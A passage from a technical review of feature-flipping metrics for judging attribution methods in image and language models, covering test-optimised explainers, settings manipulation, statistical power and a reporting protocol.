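They also cite a claim from earlier work that pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values in convolutional networks, make gradients noisy. They report that filtering out this noise raised the score of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 from 0.374 to 0.407. But 0.374 is its average over all four networks, and its ResNet-50 score was 0.397. The unfiltered scores for GradSHAP and the plain gradient are also four-network averages. If the filtered scores are for ResNet-50, as stated, the filter made both of those methods worse.

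### Rankings that act like an attack

A ranking can also score well because its top features are weak points of the network. In the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues, flipping the first pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients worked like an adversarial example, so the model's output score dropped fast and then levelled off.

When one curve drops quickly and stalls while another falls steadily, which method scores better can depend on where pixel removal stops. In this example, the areas are divided by the share of pixels removed, and lower is better.

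| Pixels removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Area to 20% | Area to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then stalls | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | **0.538** | 0.419 |
| Steady | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.675 | **0.400** |

Weak points differ between architectures, so a ranking that exploits them in one network may gain nothing in another. For example, *A Unified Study* changed photographs in ways invisible to people so that untrained networks would classify them correctly. An untrained VGG-16 then classified 99.96% correctly, but an untrained AlexNet only 64.7%. Flipping allows less freedom in the new pixel values, but the attribution does determine which pixels change.

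It is debatable whether such a ranking is unfaithful. The network responds to those pixels, so the attribution correctly shows where the network is sensitive. But it doesn't show which evidence in the photograph led to "dog".

### Signs, ties and the output tracked

Suppose four features contribute 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 to an output of 1. One attribution gives these values, and another gives only their absolute values.

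| Attribution | Order | MoRF area | LeRF area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With signs | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Sizes only | 0.7, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.60 |

The second attribution scores worse only because it ranks the negative feature above a weak positive one. If every contribution were positive, the two would tie. Ignoring signs therefore lowers a method's score most on models and inputs with a lot of evidence against the predicted class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, which compares 23 methods, finds that raw attribution values perform better than earlier work suggested.

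Setting negative scores to zero would give the right order here, but with several negative features it would create ties. Ties also arise with many methods for vision transformers, which give one score to each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. If the test removes 224 pixels per step, it splits these patches, and the order in which it removes pixels within a patch depends on the sorting routine. Averaging the scores over larger squares and removing whole squares reduces the ties and the advantage of scattered maps, but it also discards fine detail that a pixel-level method might have got right.

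A method's result also depends on whether the evaluator tracks the class score or the accuracy. *A Unified Study* points out that the two measures can favour different rankings even for a linear model, as in this example.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for class 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Score for class 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Feature A contributes most to class 1, so removing it lowers that score fastest, but the model still predicts class 1 by 2 to 1. Removing feature B instead switches the prediction to class 2, by 6 to 5. An attribution that correctly explains the score for class 1 can therefore do badly when the evaluator measures accuracy.

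### Methods built from the test itself

Some methods, such as occlusion, have an advantage because they work in much the same way as the test. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the output is high. Others optimise the test's score directly. For example, MDA, introduced in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025), searches for the best ordering of patches separately for each image.

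Ra-NEM trains a second network to do this in one pass, while the classifier itself stays unchanged.

1. The second network reads the classifier's internal activations and gives every pixel a score.
2. The training procedure adds random noise to the scores, keeps the top *k* pixels for a random *k*, and overwrites the others with zeros, a blur or noise.
3. It runs the classifier on the result and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the originally predicted class.

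Every *k* is equally likely, so the average probability equals the area under the insertion curve. A pixel is either in the top *k* or not, which would normally leave no gradient for training. Ra-NEM uses this all-or-nothing selection when it alters the image, but treats it as a smooth threshold when it computes the gradient.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a network on the deletion and insertion scores together. Their method, AHA, makes sorting smooth by giving each region a fractional share of several ranks instead of a single rank. They expected that training on single pixels would teach the network to find the classifier's weak points, so they rank squares 8 to 32 pixels wide, vary the grid's size and position, and penalise isolated peaks. AHA can also take a few extra training steps on the image it is explaining.

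Ra-NEM had the best average of the nine methods compared, at 0.494, and came first on three of the four networks. The information bottleneck method had the second-best average, 0.455, but that leaves out ViT. On the three networks where both methods have scores, Ra-NEM averaged 0.490. Five repeat training runs for ResNet-50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all slightly below the reported 0.607 but above RISE's 0.568.

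On VGG16, RISE scored highest with 0.532, while Ra-NEM came fifth with 0.395. RISE's score shows that better rankings exist than the ones Ra-NEM found, so Ra-NEM's training must have fallen well short of its goal. Møller and colleagues suggest that this happens because Ra-NEM predicts a map without testing it on the image. NEMt, an earlier method with the same kind of second network, also did badly on VGG16. A trained method's score therefore depends on how well its own network learned, as well as on the classifier.

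AHA didn't always score highest either. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for the predicted class over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. TIS, an older method, removes subsets of the patches and records the model's output.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.418 | 0.417 |
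| AHA, three extra steps | 0.527 | 0.482 | 0.450 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.439 | – |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.397 | – |
| GradCAM | 0.212 | 0.296 | 0.352 |

### Is it fair to optimise the score?

Møller and colleagues argue that if the area under these curves measures something desirable, optimising it directly is more principled than using a heuristic that may not achieve it. They train with a random *k* and three replacement values to reduce the risk of fitting one version of the test. Ra-NEM takes 0.004 seconds per image, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE.

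The objection to training an attribution method on the flipping score is that the score no longer tests the method independently. If a method never used the score, a high score is good evidence that its attributions are faithful, because poor attributions would be unlikely to get one. But a method trained on the score will tend to do well whether its attributions are faithful or exploit the classifier's reactions to strange inputs.

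The benefit of optimising can be narrow, as MDA's results show. Schinagl and colleagues ran the procedure from MDA's own code on 5,000 images that the classifier is confident about, with a blur as the replacement for insertion and black for deletion. MDA beat TIS by 0.624 to 0.565. In their standard comparison, which uses all the images and three replacements, MDA lost to TIS by 0.456 to 0.496. The two procedures differ in several ways, so the replacement value may not be the only reason for the reversal.

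Few of the other checks on these methods are fully independent. AHA narrowly beat TIS on ROAD, by 0.555 to 0.543, but ROAD is also a flipping test. On ResNet-50, Ra-NEM needed to remove 16.8% of the image to change the prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but this too measures the effect of replacing pixels with zeros. Ra-NEM's maps changed when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, as they should, and barely changed when they added slight noise to the image. But a random map would also pass the first check, and a constant map would pass the second.

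In the most informative check, the right answer was known in advance. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and its accuracy on such images rose to 100%. AHA, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses and missed the circle, which shows that a trained explainer can still reflect an older version of the model. After up to five extra training steps on the fine-tuned classifier, AHA's map shifted towards the circle. This shift is encouraging, but the check covered only one class and one artificial clue.

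Optimised methods also show what score is achievable on a given model, which can help an evaluator judge how far other methods fall short.

### Methods that keep different amounts of text

Ordinary flipping removes features in order of their attribution scores, the same number at each step for every method. Some newer tests for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1, so the number of words removed can differ between methods. They then measure how much the model's next-word predictions change.

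This gives two scores. Soft sufficiency keeps words with high attributions and rewards predictions that stay close to the original. Soft comprehensiveness removes those words and rewards predictions that move away. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that both scores favour methods whose attributions are high on average. The table gives some of the paper's results for film reviews with a Llama model. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own attribution method, combines gradients with attention weights. Value Zeroing blanks out one word at a time inside the model.

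| | Random | Grad-ELLM | Integrated Gradients | Attention | Value Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected words kept | 80 | 62 | 18 | 17 | 8 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.132 | 0.138 | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second of eight on sufficiency, simply because they kept the most text. Huang and Chan correct for this as follows.

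1. Choose a target share of words to keep, π.
2. Raise all of a method's scores for the text to the same power, α. A power above 1 lowers the scores and a power below 1 raises them, but their order stays the same.
3. Search for the α that makes the average score equal π.
4. Keep or remove words at random with the new probabilities, and average the result over 15 draws.
5. Repeat for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, and take the area under the resulting curve.

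For example, suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second 1.26, although both rank the words in the same order. With π = 0.42, α is 2 for the first method and 1 for the second, which gives both the same scores.

After the correction, random scores ranked last of nine on average sufficiency for both models tested, Llama and Mistral, though no method clearly led. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three methods on one model and two on the other, so equalising the number of words didn't make that half of the test reliable.

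Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, 0.919 against 0.887 for the next method on one and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other. The larger lead depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, where every method scored above 1.5. No score exceeded 0.82 on the other four datasets. Without the yes/no questions, Grad-ELLM's average on that model falls to 0.550, the fourth highest. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of model layers Grad-ELLM uses, keeping the value that scored best on these same metrics for each dataset and model. This gives Grad-ELLM some of the advantage of a method optimised for the test.

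The ranking of methods also depends on how the language model shifts its attention to the remaining words when others are removed. Huang and Chan repeated the test with attention fixed as it was for the complete text, and on one model Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM also came seventh of nine on ordinary insertion tests with both models. They attribute the insertion result to its dense maps, in which many words have similar scores and a little noise can change their order.

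### What the order leaves out

Because ordinary flipping uses only the order of the attributions, adding the same constant to every score makes a map look much noisier without changing its flipping score. In 2024, Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, proposed a score that takes size into account. At each step, it compares the model's output, rescaled to run between 0 and 1, with the share of the total attribution that remains in the image. The absolute difference is a penalty, which they add to the deletion score or subtract from the insertion score:

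$$\mathrm{MAS}_{\mathrm{del}}=\mathrm{mean}(M_k)+\mathrm{mean}\,|M_k-D_k|$$

where *M*ₖ is the model's output after *k* steps and *D*ₖ is the remaining share of the attribution.

If four features contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a correct attribution has no penalty, so its score is its area of 0.313. An attribution of 100, 3, 2 and 1 has the same order, but after the first removal only 6% of its total remains, while the model's output is still 0.5. Its average penalty is 0.164, which worsens its score to 0.476.

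The penalty can reverse a ranking. On a photograph of a warplane, a version of Integrated Gradients had a slightly better insertion score than Guided Backpropagation, 0.992 against 0.975. But its map was noisier, and its penalty was larger, 0.183 against 0.067. Subtracting the penalties gave final scores of 0.809 for Integrated Gradients and 0.908 for Guided Backpropagation.

The new score also ranked methods more consistently. With a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion and from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion. But Walker and colleagues compared only three methods, chosen because their maps looked very different. If one method always gives dense maps, the penalty will lower its score on every image, and alpha will rise even if the other maps are no more faithful.

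The penalty also relies on the assumption that attributions should follow the order in which the output happens to fall. For the earlier model that needs all four of its features, a fair attribution gives each a quarter of the credit. The output drops to 0 after the first removal while 75% of the attribution remains, so the average penalty is 0.375. An attribution that gives all the credit to one arbitrarily chosen feature has no penalty.

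Flipping also follows one class at a time, so it can miss an attribution that looks the same for every class. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* measures this property, which it calls target sensitivity, along with stability, the absence of noise. For one image, it arranges the attributions for all the classes as columns of a matrix, each scaled to add up to 1. It then computes the matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A large σ₁ indicates noisy maps. If all the other values are near zero, the maps for different classes are nearly the same apart from scale. The combined score is

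$$\mathrm{SSM}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}{\sigma_1}$$

With two pixels and two classes, a method that marks a different pixel for each class scores √2, about 1.41. A method that splits credit equally between the two pixels for both classes scores 1, the minimum.

The best SmoothGrad setting scored 1.00 on MNIST, possibly because its maps for the ten digits were almost identical. Alternatively, the scores in one map may have nearly cancelled out, so that scaling them to add up to 1 made that map large enough to dominate the matrix.

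LRP has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Raising γ removes noise but makes the maps for different classes more alike. The table shows which γ scored best on each metric.

| Metric | VGG16 on ImageNet | Small network on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Combined spectral score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel flipping, first 5% of pixels | 0.30 | 0.07 |

On ImageNet, the LRP setting that scored best under pixel flipping is associated with low target sensitivity in the spectral analysis. The best-scoring γ was also more than four times as high on ImageNet as on MNIST, so a version of LRP tuned by pixel flipping on one network may not be the best for another.

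## How should a comparison be sampled, tested and reported?

When one attribution method scores better than another, the evaluator has to check whether the difference could be due to chance. Testing more inputs reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for a poor replacement value or show that the result holds for another network.

### How many images would settle the MNIST comparison?

In the MNIST experiment in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, the average area under the flipping curve with dropconnect ranged from 0.490 for GradientSHAP to 0.512 for LRP. The average coefficient of variation was 1.2, so the standard deviation was about 0.6. With 500 digits, the standard error of each average is about 0.027 (0.6/√500), which is larger than the difference of 0.022 between the two methods.

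The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

images, where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the true difference. This gives about 11,700 images. With 500, the power is only about 9%.

Scoring both methods on the same images reduces the number of images needed if the scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between the scores is *ρ*, pairing multiplies that number by 1 − *ρ*. The table uses the inter-method reliability from each experiment as a rough value for *ρ*, and all the scores are for dropconnect.

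| Comparison | Difference | *σ* | *ρ* | Inputs needed, unpaired | Inputs needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: LRP and GradientSHAP | 0.022 | 0.60 | 0.036 | 11,700 | 11,300 |
| Wine Quality: LRP and SHAP | 0.043 | 0.15 | 0.821 | 190 | 35 |
| Wine Quality: LRP and Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.15 | 0.821 | 7,200 | 1,300 |

Pairing cuts the number of wines by more than 80% but barely helps on MNIST.

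These numbers are only illustrative. The coefficient of variation is an average over all the methods, so the true standard deviations for these two may differ. The formula also assumes that the average scores are roughly normally distributed. Scores for individual digits are far from normal, but averages over thousands of them are much closer.

The true MNIST difference may also be smaller than 0.022, because we picked the largest of the six differences among four methods. Testing all six pairs and correcting for multiple tests would raise the paired number to about 17,000, even if the difference were exactly 0.022.

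### What more images can't fix

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) scored the same attributions on MNIST with two ways of replacing pixels. The plain gradient scored better than LRP with random noise (20.23 against 25.19, where lower is better), but LRP scored better than the gradient with a blur (19.31 against 22.96). Testing more images would narrow the confidence intervals around both results but wouldn't show which replacement to trust.

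More images don't reduce the variation between trained networks either. If an evaluator tests *m* networks on *n* images each, the standard error of the average difference between two methods is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{mn}}$$

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true difference between networks, and *σ*_d is the standard deviation of the difference between images. Suppose *τ* is 0.02. With five networks, as in the MNIST experiment, and 11,300 digits in total, the standard error is 0.012, so a difference of 0.022 still falls short of significance. However many digits the evaluator adds, the standard error can't fall below 0.009.

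There is some evidence that this variation matters. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds, and found that the SHAP ordering of 23% of feature pairs was unstable. When the split between training and test data also varied, this rose to 37%. The paper attributes about 63% of the instability to the models and the rest to the test sets. But a new split also changes the training data, so the models' share could be larger. These figures describe the attributions, and flipping scores may vary less. Duan and colleagues found stable rankings, but their saved networks came from a single training run, so their result doesn't rule out such variation.

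Results from one dataset may not apply to another. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, with feature flipping as one of five metrics. They conclude that a dataset's complexity and the distributions of its features seem to affect the quality of explanations most. Some of the apparent difference in quality could arise because the scores that any attribution can reach vary between datasets. Either explanation is a reason to test on the dataset of interest.

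### Paired tests, intervals and medians

A paired test uses the difference between two methods' scores on each image and ignores how hard the image is. In this example, lower scores are better.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Method Q | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

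The differences have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.016, so the standard error of the mean is 0.007. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.05, which excludes zero. In an unpaired test, the standard error would be 0.20 and the same difference would not be statistically significant.

Gevaert and colleagues use paired t-tests in two stages. They first compare every method with a random attribution for each image, requiring *p* < 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For methods that pass, they report Cohen's *d*, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. They then compare promising methods with each other and report the probability of superiority, the share of images on which one method beats the other. In the example above, *d* is 1.9 and P's probability of superiority is 100%.

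With 14 methods and 256 images, a method passes the first stage with a *d* of only about 0.21. If the differences are normally distributed, a method with that *d* beats a random attribution on only 58% of images. Gevaert and colleagues also rescale *d* so that the best method on each metric gets 1, which hides how far above chance even the best method is.

They recommend six steps for choosing an attribution method:

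1. Choose a baseline, such as a random attribution or an edge detector.
2. Choose metrics and replacement values, either from knowledge of the task or with a small pilot study. In a pilot, keep metrics that have a high Krippendorff's alpha and don't correlate strongly with one another.
3. Randomise the network's weights and discard methods whose attributions stay similar.
4. Score the remaining methods on a larger sample.
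5. Test each method against the baseline.
6. Compare the best methods in pairs, and take computing time into account.

They tried this on ImageNet with a pilot of 64 images, discarded metrics with an alpha below 0.3, and then used 256 images. The guidelines narrowed the choice to DeepSHAP and GradCAM but not to a single method, because each did better on some metrics.

Two of the cut-offs are debatable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even a metric with an alpha of 0.05 gives an average ranking with a reliability of 0.93 over 256 images, so discarding metrics with an alpha below 0.3 is too strict for comparing averages. For the randomised-weights test, Gevaert and colleagues rejected methods with a correlation above 0.2 in their main experiments but above 0.05 in the ImageNet example, and the choice of cut-off can determine which methods reach the final comparison.

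When a few images have extreme scores, the mean and median can favour different methods. Suppose lower scores are better, and P scores 0.02 lower than Q on nine images but 0.50 higher on the tenth. Q is better by 0.032 on the mean difference, while P is better by 0.02 on the median difference. Reporting both shows that one image decided the average.

An evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for either measure by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the images with replacement and recalculating the measure each time. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Each resample must keep all the methods' scores for an image together. To generalise to new networks, the evaluator must resample the networks as well.

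### How many points on the curve?

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 points on its flipping curve if the evaluator removes one pixel at a time. Running the model at every point is usually too slow. Møller and colleagues give a limit on the error from averaging *n* randomly chosen points out of *d*. Their proof uses an inequality by Serfling for sampling without replacement, but the printed result omits a square. The range *b* − *a*, from the lowest point on the curve to the highest, should appear squared:

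$$P(|\text{error}|>t)\le 2\exp\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{\left(1-\frac{n-1}{d}\right)(b-a)^2}\right)$$

*Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) discusses Serfling's result and improves on it when the sample includes more than half the points. We can also confirm the square by changing units. Multiplying every output by ten also multiplies the error *t* and the range by ten, but the probability must stay the same, which works only if both are squared.

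The omission doesn't matter for a curve that runs from 0 to 1, because the range is 1. For such a curve, the table gives the number of random points needed to keep the error within 0.05 with 95% probability.

| Input | Points on the full curve | Random points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 50,176 | 728 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 381 |
| Wine | 11 | All 11 |

For raw class scores with a range of 10, an error of 0.5 is also 5% of the range, so a photograph still needs 728 points, whereas the printed formula would give 74.

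Most evaluators need far fewer points, because this limit covers curves of any shape. If the curve never rises, ten equal steps joined by straight lines keep the error to at most 0.05. Real curves sometimes rise, so it's worth doubling the number of steps on a few images to see whether the area changes.

Extra images are usually a better use of computing time than extra points on each curve. If the curve is a straight line from 1 to 0, estimating the area under it from ten random points gives an error variance of about 0.008. The variance between MNIST digits was about 0.36, so using only ten points would add about 2% to the variance.

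### A test without random sampling

Random sampling is a bigger problem for infidelity, a related metric. It adds random noise to the input many times, uses the attribution to predict each change in output, and averages the squared prediction errors. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that infidelity needed hundreds of samples per image to separate attribution methods.

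Their alternative modifies feature flipping. Ordinary flipping suits methods such as Integrated Gradients, which explain the difference between an input and a reference. It can wrongly penalize the plain gradient, which shows what happens when a feature increases slightly. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 2 and the replacement value is 0. Replacing a value of 3 lowers the output by 6, and replacing a value of −3 raises it by 6. The gradient is correctly 2 in both cases, but ordinary flipping counts the rise as a mistake.

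Directed Prediction Change (DPC) reverses the sign of the change in such cases. For feature *i*, removed at step *t*, it is

$$\mathrm{DPC}_t=\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,\operatorname{sign}(x_i-b_i)\left[f(x^{(t)})-f(x^{(t-1)})\right]$$

where *a*ᵢ is the attribution, *x*ᵢ is the original value and *b*ᵢ is the replacement. Both removals in the example now count as drops of 6. The final score is a weighted area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. (The printed formula uses the sign of the altered value instead of the sign of *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. With a replacement of zero, every DPC value would then be zero, so this is probably a slip.)

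On skin photographs, DPC needed 40 model runs per image and infidelity needed 640. DPC was 8.3 times as fast by mean running time and 9.9 times as fast by median. The table gives Spearman's ρ between the two metrics over different settings of the attribution methods. If the metrics agree, ρ should be negative, because a good attribution has low infidelity and high DPC.

| Data and model | All methods except LIME | LIME only |
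|---|---|---|
| Loans, linear model | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Loans, neural network | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skin photographs, linear model | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin photographs, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

The metrics agree moderately or well, except in two of the LIME results. Iselborn and colleagues attribute those exceptions to outliers and to infidelity scores that barely differ, and conclude that the exceptions support DPC. But they also treat agreement with infidelity as support for DPC, so this comparison could hardly have counted against DPC.

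DPC corrects for the direction of each replacement but not its size. If one feature has a weight of 2 and changes by 0.1, while another has a weight of 1 and changes by 3, replacing the second changes the output far more, so DPC would still penalise the gradient for ranking the first feature higher.

Iselborn and colleagues describe DPC as trustworthy because it is deterministic. Repeating the test on the same attribution gives the same score, but it also repeats any bias from the replacement value. The score still depends on which images the evaluator chose.

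### Choosing the settings that make a method win

Because no one knows the correct settings for a flipping test, a researcher can try several and publish the one that favours a particular method. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested how far this could go. They compared LRP, the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, on four image datasets. They chose 18 combinations of settings from common practice:

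- three step sizes;
- three replacements (two kinds of random noise and a blur);
- attributions with or without normalisation.

For each method, they then searched for the combination that most favoured it over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could give any of the three the best (lowest) score.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
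| No method (usual settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Manipulation didn't always work. Across the four datasets, the favoured method didn't already win with the usual settings in eight cases, and the search put it first in three of them. On ImageNet, the gradient won every time. But the search could have missed some winning combinations, because it maximised the difference between scores rather than the chance of coming first.

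Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for the best score for each method separately, and lowered LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. Part of this drop is probably an artefact of the step size. Some of their MNIST scores are around 50, which is possible only if they added up the outputs without dividing by the number of steps. Removing twice as many pixels per step would then roughly halve the score for any attribution. This doesn't affect their findings about when the best-scoring method changes, because all three methods had the same settings in those comparisons.

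To make comparisons less dependent on the choice of settings, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. With the usual settings, the gradient had scored best on three of the four datasets, so averaging changed the conclusion. LRP's lead over Kernel SHAP is much smaller than the variation between settings, which had a standard deviation of 0.14 for LRP and 0.31 for Kernel SHAP.

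This defence takes a lot of computing time, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen settings could make manipulation easier. For example, a researcher whose method does well with blurring could include four strengths of blur and only one kind of noise. The average also gives an unsuitable replacement as much weight as a good one. Choosing the settings before seeing any scores, and publishing the ranking for each setting, would make manipulation harder.

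### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use feature attributions:

1. the model, its training and the output explained;
2. what counts as a feature, and how the study groups or displays the attributions;
3. the reference input;
4. what it means for a feature to be absent;
5. the path or sampling method;
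6. the formal axioms that the method satisfies;
7. the number of samples, random seeds and approximation error;
8. the result of randomising the model or the training labels;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. known weaknesses that apply to the study.

Sarpong and Commey offer their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It mainly covers how a study produced its attributions, so researchers could complete it and still omit much of what readers need to interpret a flipping score. In one of their examples, the faithfulness entry is an insertion score of 0.74. The example gives the reference input for the attribution, but not the replacement value for the insertion test, the number of images, a confidence interval or the score of a random ordering.

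### A short protocol

The steps below add those details and address each source of variation separately.

| Step | Source of variation it controls |
|---|---|
| Before seeing any scores, fix the removal order, step size, stopping point, tracked output and normalisation. | Choosing settings that favour one method |
| Use at least two plausible replacement values and publish the ranking for each. | Replacement value |
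| Score a random ordering and an edge detector alongside the methods. | Outputs that fall whichever features the evaluator removes |
| Draw inputs at random, or state how you selected them, and report each class separately. | Selection of inputs and differences between classes |
| Run a pilot to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences. Then choose enough inputs to detect the smallest difference that would matter in practice. | Chance differences between inputs |
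| Give every method the same inputs, random replacement values and, for uncertainty, dropout masks. | Noise that differs between methods |
| Record the same evenly spaced points for every method, and check a few curves with twice as many. | Error in the area under the curve |
| Repeat the comparison on several separately trained networks, and on each architecture and dataset the conclusion is meant to cover. | Training, architecture and dataset |
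| Report the mean and median paired differences with confidence intervals, the share of inputs each method wins, and the number of comparisons made. | Extreme scores and chance findings from multiple tests |
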